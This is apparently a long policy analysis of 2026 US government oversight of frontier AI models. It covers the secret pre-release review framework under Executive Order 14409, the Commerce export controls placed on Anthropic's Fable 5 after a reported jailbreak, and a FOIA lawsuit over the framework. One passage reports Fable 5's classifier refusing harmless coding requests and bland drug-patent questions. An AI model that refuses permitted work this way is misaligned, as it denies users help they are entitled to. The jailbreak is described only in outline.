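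The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold the details of a test, but not to stop publishing altogether, since CAISI could report which models it had tested and its general conclusions without helping an attacker. The decision may also have had a bureaucratic motive, as some officials believed the executive order gave CAISI's work to a new group.

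The instruction became public on June 9, three days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The instruction may explain why the public knows CAISI's opinion of Anthropic's repaired safeguards only from Anthropic. CAISI was expected to continue testing models and sharing results within the government, so officials could have been well informed throughout. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

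### Who the testers answer to

The centre has also developed closer ties to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, a technology news site, describes an October plan to transfer three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre.

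In November the Associated Press reported, in the article carried by ABC News, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The head of the centre's parent agency was running it temporarily, because its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

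Critics worry that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre was already part of the Commerce Department and so answered to a cabinet secretary. But having White House officials direct its staff is different from having a cabinet secretary oversee it, particularly when one of those officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing.

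There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. If someone did, outsiders would be unlikely to find out, because they have neither the reports nor the terms that govern how the centre may use its findings. They would probably have to rely on a staff member willing to speak, or on a developer that had received the original result and had a reason to reveal it.

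## The 2026 US release conditions and the unpublished review framework

The testing agreements gave officials access to new models. In the summer of 2026, officials also began to influence when developers could release those models and to whom. The executive order behind the new review system is public, but outsiders know about the Commerce Department's letters to Anthropic and the framework for reviewing later models mainly from press reports.

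### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. The order gave several agencies 60 days to create a way to test advanced models and a procedure for reviewing them before release.

The order makes the testing classified. Agencies must develop a benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

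The review procedure is a voluntary framework, which the order does not designate as classified. It lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model they are developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those trusted partners, who get early access partly so that they can make critical infrastructure more secure.

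The 30 days run up to a model's release to trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as running up to its public release. The public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. An earlier, unsigned draft would have allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

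The order requires officials who get access to a model to follow suitable rules on nondisclosure, cybersecurity and intellectual property. These rules protect the developer's model. They do not require the government to keep the framework secret, but the order does not require it to publish the framework either.

The order leaves its most important term, covered frontier model, for the agencies to define. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes the missing definition and warns that reviews could miss risks if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The order sets no penalty for declining. It also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It gives companies no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer could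 not, for example, sue under the order if officials kept its model for 45 days.

### The three Commerce documents

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power against Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

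Officials first asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. The June 12 directive followed, and its licence requirement for foreign users also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the directive was justified. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's response to problems with the release and describes a loss of trust. Anthropic reports that every other model it tested, including its less capable Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. If so, suspending Fable 5 did little to keep that code from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government has not published an assessment for comparison.

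Other developers cannot tell from this dispute what would lead Commerce to act again. A modest jailbreak may be enough, or Anthropic might have avoided the directive by responding differently.

In the second document, a letter dated June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in Annex A, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Axios, which saw the letter, reports that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a controlled product reaches people who should not have it. Lutnick had decided that there were appropriate safeguards.

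The model with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because Commerce was relying on limits on who could use it. If so, the list in Annex A was the main safety condition for Mythos 5, and outsiders cannot read it.

The letter gives little detail about what else Anthropic had agreed to. Lutnick wrote that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases for the Covered Models", without elaborating. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that it was unclear what the company had needed to do to satisfy officials about jailbreaks.

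The third document, the June 30 letter, lifted the remaining controls and listed the three commitments that Reuters summarised: to deal with security risks, cooperate on protocols and report malicious activity.

The law firm Steptoe describes the commitment on protocols as an agreement to "coordinate future launches with the government". That would be a bigger concession than agreeing on how officials will test a model, because it suggests that officials have some say over the release date. The word "releases" in the June 26 letter supports Steptoe's reading, but a promise to work with officials on releases does not necessarily give them a veto.

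In the June 26 letter, Lutnick also reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" for both models if circumstances changed. He did not specify which circumstances, so he could adjust the requirements without showing that Anthropic had broken a promise. The June 30 letter may not repeat this clause, but Commerce did not need one to impose the original controls.

### What would count as a breach

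Anthropic announced four commitments of its own on June 30. They cover access to new models before release, information about safeguards and misuse, joint research, and a common standard for the industry. They only partly overlap with the three that Reuters reported.

| Subject | Commerce's letters, as reported | Anthropic's account | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them | Investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and share new safeguards for testing | Ignoring a serious jailbreak would; a slow repair might, but no public text sets a deadline |
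| Future models | Cooperate on protocols, standards and releases | Give officials early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security | Refusing all access would; giving access a day before release might |
| Malicious activity | Report it | Notify officials of significant misuse and share threat reports before publishing them | Hiding a major attack would; the threshold for smaller incidents is unclear |
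| Joint research | Not among the three reported commitments | Provide dedicated staff and "a significant compute allocation" | Unclear, as this may not be a condition at all |
| Industry standard | Standards for the two models | Work towards a voluntary standard with the government and other companies | Probably only a refusal to take part |

Some of Anthropic's promises are specific enough for officials to check easily. Officials will know whether the company's technical staff worked alongside their evaluators, whether threat reports arrived before publication, and whether the company joined the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order created. The public could also check whether the company joined if the clearinghouse named its members.

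Most of the other conditions depend on words such as "significant", "early" and "quickly". Facebook's 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission was more precise because it set a minimum number of affected users and a deadline for reporting. Anthropic's published promise to report misuse includes neither, though the full letter might.

Anthropic has proposed a scale that could make "significant" more precise. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Commerce and Anthropic adopted it, they could require a report for any jailbreak above a certain score. But Anthropic presented the scale as a draft for the industry, and there is no public sign that Commerce has made it part of the agreement.

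Anthropic describes its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, but does not identify which ones it had to make to get the controls lifted. If it later reduced the computing power it gives to government researchers, Commerce could treat this as a broken condition or as an ordinary change to a voluntary programme, and outsiders would not know which was right.

The same problem affects the new classifier, the one safety measure users can observe. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding than before. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. Steptoe's columnist had already found Fable 5 reluctant to answer bland questions about drug patents, and thought it seemed "even touchier than before" after its return. Anthropic intends to refine the classifier to reduce these false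 alarms. Users cannot tell how far Anthropic may go without breaking its agreement with Commerce, or whether the agreement covers the classifier at all.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of organisations instead of to everyone, as it had planned. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, chief executive Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the government had requested it. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that it did not believe "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default".

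About 20 organisations got access. Steptoe says the White House approved them, and notes that the list is not public and nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI makes a weaker claim, calling them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that the company told officials whom it had chosen. Officials would have much more power if they could reject customers than if they were only told who the customers were.

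On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, and the company released the model the next day. No public document explains what OpenAI had to do during those 13 days. Officials may have run further tests, asked for stronger safeguards or simply wanted time for the 20 organisations to repair their own systems. Outsiders have even less to examine than in Anthropic's case, where journalists saw two letters.

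Google's experience appears to have been easier. On July 21 it announced that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### What the government showed to companies in August

The framework was due on August 1. Two days later, a White House official told reporters that it had been finished by the deadline. The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

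On August 4 officials went through the framework with companies in Washington. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms attended. According to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), three sources told Axios that the White House planned to give the details only to companies taking part in the process. Companies the White House had not invited did not know what the document contained.

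Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The administration did not publicly explain the decision. The government would have reason to remove test details or a threshold from the published version because the benchmarking is classified, but that does not obviously explain why it cannot publish the rest, such as how a company applies for a review or who decides.

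Much of what outsiders know about the contents comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the main points are these:

- The framework covers closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own services or its partners, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks.
- It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
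- It excludes open models, which anyone can download, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the 30-day review, employees have only limited access to the model. The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions. This makes the results more relevant to what the public will use but leaves the developer less time to fix a serious problem. Changing a classifier may take days, as Anthropic showed in June, but retraining a model can take much longer.

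The review framework excludes open models, which is a large gap. The executive order applies to AI models in general, without this exception, so someone who read only the order would misunderstand what the government reviews. Testing before release is especially valuable for open models because developers cannot recall them once downloaded, and users can often remove their safeguards. The government may have had good reasons for the exception, such as supporting American open models against Chinese competition, but it does not have to defend that choice because it has not published the framework.

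The missing definitions also make it hard to tell which models qualify as "state-of-the-art." The standard changes with every major release, so a model might qualify in August and not in December. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials use precise figures from the classified tests or decide case by case with no fixed threshold. If there are precise figures, participating companies can at least ask whether their model qualifies.

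The Axios report does not make clear which employees the access limits cover, so they could be an important safety measure or a minor one. If they apply to the developer's own staff, they reduce the risk that someone misuses or steals a powerful model before testing is finished, but they would also slow the company's research. If they apply only to government staff, they mainly protect the developer's secrets.

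Little has changed since August. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) describes how a coalition of groups from the left and the right called on the government in September to publish the framework, and how developers of open models, who had mostly missed the August preview, had their own reasons to want it. Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information. At the end of October, the administration refused to release the text in a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports, based on the government's list of withheld records, that the document is seven pages long and dated July 31.

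*The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published on the legal website Lawfare on October 13, lists questions including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question could bear on Anthropic's decision in September not to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic may have had no choice if the framework forbids such sharing, but if the framework allows it, the company or US officials made a decision that they could explain. The British public does not know which is the case, though British officials may.

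### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The administration describes the system as voluntary cooperation. IAPP reports that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry" when it came out. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the order, argues that it standardises what companies were already doing. OpenAI, for example, had a programme giving trusted cybersecurity teams access to a model before its wide release.

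Releasing a model to a small group first is not by itself evidence of government pressure. Anthropic chose to give its first Mythos model to a select group earlier in the year, before any order required it. But OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 and changed its plan because the government asked.

Critics believe the government has created a licensing system in practice. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who used to work for the Trump administration, predicted this when Trump signed the order. He argued in *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on June 26, 2026, that the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reached a similar conclusion. It argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, although no single step did, because the administration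 now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it.

Adam Conner wrote both that article and the Lawfare analysis, whose title includes the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system", so the two pieces represent one person's view. Ball's agreement is stronger evidence that the criticism is not simply partisan.

Lutnick's statement also supports the critics. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that when Commerce lifted the controls, he wrote on X that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That sounds more like permission to release a product, and the decision had that effect in practice, though he may have meant only that foreign users no longer needed a licence under export-control law.

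The disagreement depends partly on what a licence is. In an ordinary licensing system, selling a product without an authority's permission is illegal in itself. The executive order creates no such rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 without breaking the law, and OpenAI could legally have refused the request to limit GPT-5.6. On this definition, the administration is right.

Critics have a good case that the arrangement is a licensing system, if that means developers do not expect to keep a major model on the market without official approval. But their evidence comes mostly from two releases in June and July, before the framework was complete. Outsiders have less basis for judging how officials have behaved since, because they have neither the framework nor a record of the decisions made under it.

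Some critics of the secrecy accept that the government should review these models. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls review before release "reasonable in principle" because models with advanced cyber capabilities have both civilian and military uses. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

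Its main concern is that officials could easily abuse the present system. For example, they could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. The article presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that anyone has chosen partners for political reasons. But a licensing law would normally require officials to publish their criteria and let a rejected company appeal. A voluntary system can omit both protections because, in theory, nobody has been refused anything.

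### How export controls change what "voluntary" means

Just Security expects that courts would quickly stop the administration from using the executive order to make review compulsory. But Commerce acted against Anthropic without relying on the order, using its existing power to require export licences. That power also covers giving foreign nationals in the United States access to controlled technology.

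This power restricts only access by foreign persons and does not forbid a company to sell a model to Americans. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, but a developer that could might keep its American customers if Commerce took the same action again. The developer would still lose its foreign customers and might have to stop some of its own researchers from working with the model.

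For most developers, taking part in a review means accepting a delay to reduce the risk of a worse one. OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days. Customers had already started using Anthropic's models when they became unavailable to the public for 19 days, and the company did not know in advance how long the shutdown would last. Two cases are too few to show that cooperating is always less disruptive, but other developers will have noticed the difference. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the directive as evidence of the control the US government can exert over any AI lab.

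Companies have other reasons to cooperate. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a major customer for many of them. A source told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A developer might agree to a review even if Commerce had never used export controls, so its agreement does not prove that it felt threatened.

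The secrecy of the threshold probably adds to the pressure. If the government published a clear threshold, a developer whose model fell below it could skip the review with some confidence. Without one, asking officials is safer, and a company that has asked may find it hard to ignore the answer. This could improve safety if it leads to the review of dangerous models that their developers had underestimated. It also gives officials influence over models that the framework may not cover.

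How voluntary the system is depends most on what happens to a developer that declines a review. Commerce restricted Fable 5 after outside researchers reported a jailbreak and Anthropic resisted an informal request to withdraw the model. The department has not publicly used export controls against a company just for refusing to take part. If officials would act only on evidence that a particular model is dangerous, a developer that declines faces only the ordinary risk that someone will find a serious flaw. But the review is effectively compulsory if they would impose controls because of the refusal itself. The seven-page framework may explain which of these applies, and the companies that attended the August meetings may already know.

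## Freedom-of-information law and the suit over the framework

In August 2026 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to request the review framework. In response, the government has cited four of the law's nine exemptions, some of which fit much better than others.

### From a request to a judge

After a requester writes to an agency and describes the records they want, the agency has 20 working days to decide whether to release them. A group that mainly works to inform the public can ask for faster processing if the matter is urgent, and the agency must decide on that request within ten calendar days.

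If the agency refuses to release the records, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can go straight to court. The judge considers the matter afresh, and the agency must justify whatever it withholds, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado explains in one such case.

Because requesters have to argue about documents they have never read, the federal appeals court in Washington required agencies in *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973) to list what they withhold and justify each item. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. A judge who finds the index unconvincing can read the records privately, as Judge Contreras did with some of the Siemens monitor's papers.

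An agency cannot withhold a whole document just because part of it is exempt, and must release whatever it can reasonably separate. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) cites a 1977 ruling and asks the government to state, wherever it thinks separation is impossible, what proportion of the document is exempt and how the exempt material is spread through it. An agency can withhold exempt material only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure.

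Agencies often miss FOIA's deadlines. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, by a lawyer who has litigated requests for journalists for over a decade, reports that both new requests, at 1.7 million, and the backlog reached record highs in the 2025 fiscal year. The Department of Education took an average of 171 days to complete even a simple request. Many reporters have stopped using FOIA for projects with shorter deadlines than a book.

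### Four exemptions

The government has relied on these exemptions for the framework and related records:

- **Exemption 1** covers information that officials have properly classified, under an executive order, in the interest of national defence or foreign policy.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute specifically shields from disclosure.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that the government obtained from someone outside it and that is privileged or confidential.
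- **Exemption 5** covers communications within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. These include advice and drafts that come before a decision, confidential legal advice, and communications that inform the president's own decisions.

### Critical Mass and Argus Leader

Exemption 4 is the most important exemption for information that companies give regulators. From 1974, courts generally treated such information as confidential only if releasing it would make similar information harder for the government to obtain, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

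In 1992 the appeals court in Washington stopped applying this test to information that companies provide voluntarily. A consortium of nuclear utilities had compiled reports on the safety and reliability of power plants, using candid comments from employees, and given them to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sought access to them. According to ELR's case summary, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the court held that Exemption 4 protects any commercial information that a company supplies voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public.

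Under this rule, the outcome depends on the company's own habits. Nobody has to show that publication would cause harm, and a developer that has never published a certain kind of safety test is in a stronger position than one that usually publishes it.

The Supreme Court went further in a case about food stamps. The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much individual shops received through the programme. FDLI's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2020) recounts that the trial court accepted that release might cause the shops some commercial harm, but did not find that the harm would be "substantial", and ordered the department to release the data. The department chose not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case.

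The association won in 2019, when the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy (Department of Justice, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media*, 2019). The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. It rejected the requirement to show substantial competitive harm, even for information that a company had to provide.

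Neither ruling changed the requirement that the information be commercial. The 2018 decision on the Siemens monitor's reports therefore probably still stands after *Argus Leader*, because Contreras ruled that much of the material was not commercial.

### Why a voluntary regime can reveal less

The government had long promised shops privacy to persuade them to take part in the food stamp programme, according to Justia's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Officials who want AI developers to submit models for review have a similar reason to promise secrecy, and that promise then becomes part of the legal argument for withholding what the developers submit.

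Officials running a compulsory system have less need to make such promises, and they must publish more of the rules. FOIA requires agencies to publish rules of general application in the Federal Register, and an agency generally cannot enforce an unpublished rule against people who did not know about it. If Congress made review before release mandatory, the government would therefore have to state publicly which models developers must submit before it could punish them for not submitting one. A formally voluntary framework can work unpublished as long as the participating companies know what it contains.

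A mandatory system would do much less to help outsiders see test results than to help them see the rules. Since *Argus Leader*, companies can often keep commercial information from the public even when the law forced them to give it to the government. Test results could therefore stay secret unless the law that created the system also required their publication.

### The suit

On August 7, 2026, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests to the Treasury, the White House science office, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House office that coordinates cyber policy. It asked for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved, and the framework's legal authority. It also asked for equivalent records about GOLD EAGLE, the executive order's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

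ONCD replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources. The office was small and had proposed its FOIA regulations only that March. It had received just 13 requests in the third quarter of the fiscal year but had a backlog of 144 (Office of the National Cyber Director, 2026). The science office told Protect Democracy to send its request by another route, and Commerce and the Treasury did not respond within the ten days to the request for faster treatment.

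Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on September 1, in *Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*. Three of them still had three days left before their 20-day deadline, so the immediate dispute was over speed. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), Protect Democracy argued that the records would soon lose much of their value. GOLD EAGLE depended on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information that was due to expire on September 30, and Congress was deciding whether to renew it. New models were also going through review. The group asked the judge to order the agencies to finish searching by September 15 and to hand over the records and a Vaughn index by September 30.

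Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asked for the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around the benchmarks and the thresholds that determine which models the framework covers. It did not ask for the benchmarks or thresholds themselves, and it stressed that it was not seeking classified information. It also argued that researchers studying OpenAI's Hugging Face incident could not tell whether the government's reviews tested for that kind of failure.

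On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories: the framework's text, records setting out GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation for AI companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. The Information describes an agreement between the two sides that month. On October 30 ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies that they had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and were withholding every page.

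### What the index contains

Protect Democracy has posted the reply and index on its website. The table follows the account by Bot Mutiny, a news site.

| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions | Description or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 | The letter cites national security, the 2015 information-sharing law and privilege |
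| Draft executive order on AI security | May 24 | 7 | 5 | Includes discussion of legal authority between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch |
| 28 messages to AI developers naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 | The names derive from confidential customer lists that ONCD received for national security purposes |

Outsiders can learn even from this that officials were sending developers the names of trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework, and were still doing so in mid-September. One of the 28 messages is a letter from Commerce, possibly the June 26 letter about Mythos 5.

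The description also bears on whether officials could reject any of OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6, which remains an open question. Bot Mutiny says the messages identify partners "cleared" for early access, and the government says the names came from customer lists. This suggests that developers proposed customers and officials decided which ones to accept. That inference rests on a few words, and the index does not match messages to particular models.

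The index lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Either the agencies never gave companies written terms, or their search missed them. Protect Democracy could ask the judge to examine the search.

### How an "unclassified" framework became a national security secret

On August 3, a White House official explained to Axios why the government was not describing the finished framework, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Less than three months later, the government claimed in its letter that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security".

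The official may have been speaking loosely, or may not have known that part of the document was classified. Officials may also have classified it later. Executive Order 13526, the general order on classification, allows this even after someone has filed a FOIA request, provided that a senior official directs the decision or personally takes part in it, and considers each document separately. The government has not publicly explained who classified the framework or when. If officials classified it on July 31, the August remark was a mistake, but classification after August 7 would look more like a response to the request.

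The government's best argument is that releasing the framework could expose parts of the benchmarking process, which is classified. The framework given to developers describes how officials decide whether a model is covered, so it may reveal what the tests measure or where the threshold lies. A foreign government could use that information to work out which abilities US officials can detect. The June executive order does not designate the framework as classified, but officials can still classify it under their ordinary powers. An anonymous remark to a reporter does not declassify anything, and judges give considerable weight to officials' predictions about national security.

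But a secret threshold does not justify withholding all seven pages. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, saw no good reason to hide "how the program works". The framework must repeat at least some of what President Trump has already published, such as the 30-day limit, and it is hard to see how releasing those sentences could damage national security.

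The August meetings with companies create another difficulty. Officials can lawfully show classified material to company employees who have security clearances and need to know the contents. Large contractors may well have sent such employees, but smaller firms also attended. If anyone who saw the full text had no clearance, either officials mishandled classified information or the text was not classified at the time. A judge could settle this by asking who attended and what they saw.

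### Whether a document shared with companies is internal

Exemption 5 lets officials exchange advice candidly before they make a decision. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975) that it does not generally protect the resulting policy. The framework looks much more like a policy than advice. The White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline", and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement.

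The exemption also covers only communications that stay within the government. Courts have sometimes treated communications from outside consultants as internal, but in 2001 the Supreme Court refused to do the same for Native American tribes that had written to the Interior Department about how to divide scarce water. The tribes were arguing for their own interests, so their letters were not internal. AI developers similarly have an interest in how officials review their products. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the August meeting.

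The government can answer that the document was not final. Forlini reported that companies had come to review "the current draft", and the Daily Signal found people defending the secrecy by saying the document was still evolving. The administration was considering extending it to open models. Officials could reasonably want to test proposals on the companies without having every version treated as settled policy.

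The agencies' claim that the framework is a draft is less convincing because they were already clearing partners for early access to a covered model, and continued to do so for at least six weeks after the meeting. Agencies cannot easily keep a policy secret as a draft while they apply it. Calling it a draft also would not solve the problem that outsiders with interests of their own had read it.

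The government therefore has a better chance with the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents as well as drafts. Trump ordered the framework, and his advisers may have sent it to him for a decision. The privilege can protect a document even when an agency holds it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request, oversimplified when he objected in the Daily Signal that ONCD and the other agencies "do not have executive privilege".

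But the privilege exists so that presidents can get advice in confidence, and officials showed this document to companies to explain how a programme would work. In 2013, a federal trial judge in Washington ordered the government to release an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that officials had distributed widely within the executive branch. Other judges do not have to follow that ruling, and it would not help Protect Democracy if the framework is properly classified. If Exemption 1 does not apply, however, withholding the framework would be harder to defend than withholding the directive was, because people outside the government have seen the framework.

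Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version, and it includes a discussion with government lawyers. Protect Democracy may receive none of it, or only the parts that do not reveal advice. The government offered this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. Its lawyers may have written a fuller opinion that the search did not cover. If they did not, the agencies have been running both programmes without a final document that explains their legal basis.

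### The names of trusted partners

The government has a strong claim under Exemption 4 to withhold customer lists. Businesses usually keep them private, since a competitor could use them to approach the same buyers. If ONCD also promised to keep the lists confidential, the facts would closely resemble *Argus Leader*. The government could also cite security, because a list of organisations with early access to a model that is good at hacking could show criminals whom to target.

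Protect Democracy can reply that the developers supplied a list of customers but the government decided whom to approve, and Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government created. A court might find it hard to separate the approvals from the list, since publishing the approvals would reveal some of the customers. Removing the names would be easier, and a judge could order the agencies to black them out of the 46 pages of messages and release the dates, the models and any conditions attached to access. A partner that has announced its own access would have little claim to confidentiality.

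A redacted version would not answer the group's concern about favouritism. In its complaint, the group asks whether some companies or countries get access through "undue influence", and people could not check this without at least some of the names. They could still see whether officials gave reasons for their decisions.

Exemption 3 looks like the weakest ground for withholding both the messages and the framework. The 2015 law protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. An indicator is information about a threat, such as a software flaw or a method of attack, and a defensive measure is a technique or procedure for protecting a computer system. A list of customers fits neither definition. The government could argue that the framework describes a defensive procedure, because early access helps partners defend their systems, and that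 parts of it came from the developers. But officials wrote the framework and shared it with companies, so it isn't information that companies gave the government.

The law's expiry date probably makes little difference. The law continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, and every record in the index dates from before September 30.

### What a judge could still order

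Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by November 6. In a case like this, the government normally files sworn statements to support its index, and each side then asks the judge to rule without a trial. The judge could read all 60 pages in an afternoon, but a ruling could still take years. The Siemens case took four, and AI developers release major models every few weeks or months.

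Protect Democracy's most likely route to a partial victory is the government's duty to separate exempt material from the rest. The government has to defend its claim that not one sentence can be released, and the group does not have to show that the framework contains no secrets. If the group wins, it will receive the version dated July 31 and will have to file a new request for any changes officials have made since the agencies searched their files.

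## Reasons to keep terms confidential

Keeping terms confidential could improve safety by denying attackers useful details, preventing developers from training their models to pass a specific test, or making companies more candid with officials. It may also protect a company's business and help the two sides reach agreement quickly. Whether secrecy makes anyone safer is a separate question from whether the Freedom of Information Act allows the government to withhold the terms.

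These arguments justify different degrees of secrecy for an agreement's terms, the evidence of compliance, and the technical annex. The terms are what the company must do. The evidence is what officials learn about the company's compliance, such as test results and incident reports. A technical annex is an attachment for details like exact thresholds, test questions and known weaknesses.

### What the administration and developers have said

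The administration has offered few reasons in public. The August remark that officials do not broadcast everything unclassified is hardly a reason. The government's October letter to Protect Democracy gave legal grounds for refusing a request, but only after the group had sued.

Officials have explained even less about why the government's AI testing centre stopped publishing its findings. The reported concern about misuse came from unnamed sources. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a growing debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models. When the Associated Press asked about the centre in November, the White House did not answer the agency's specific questions, according to ABC News. It pointed instead to President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on risks that he had commissioned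 from his science advisers.

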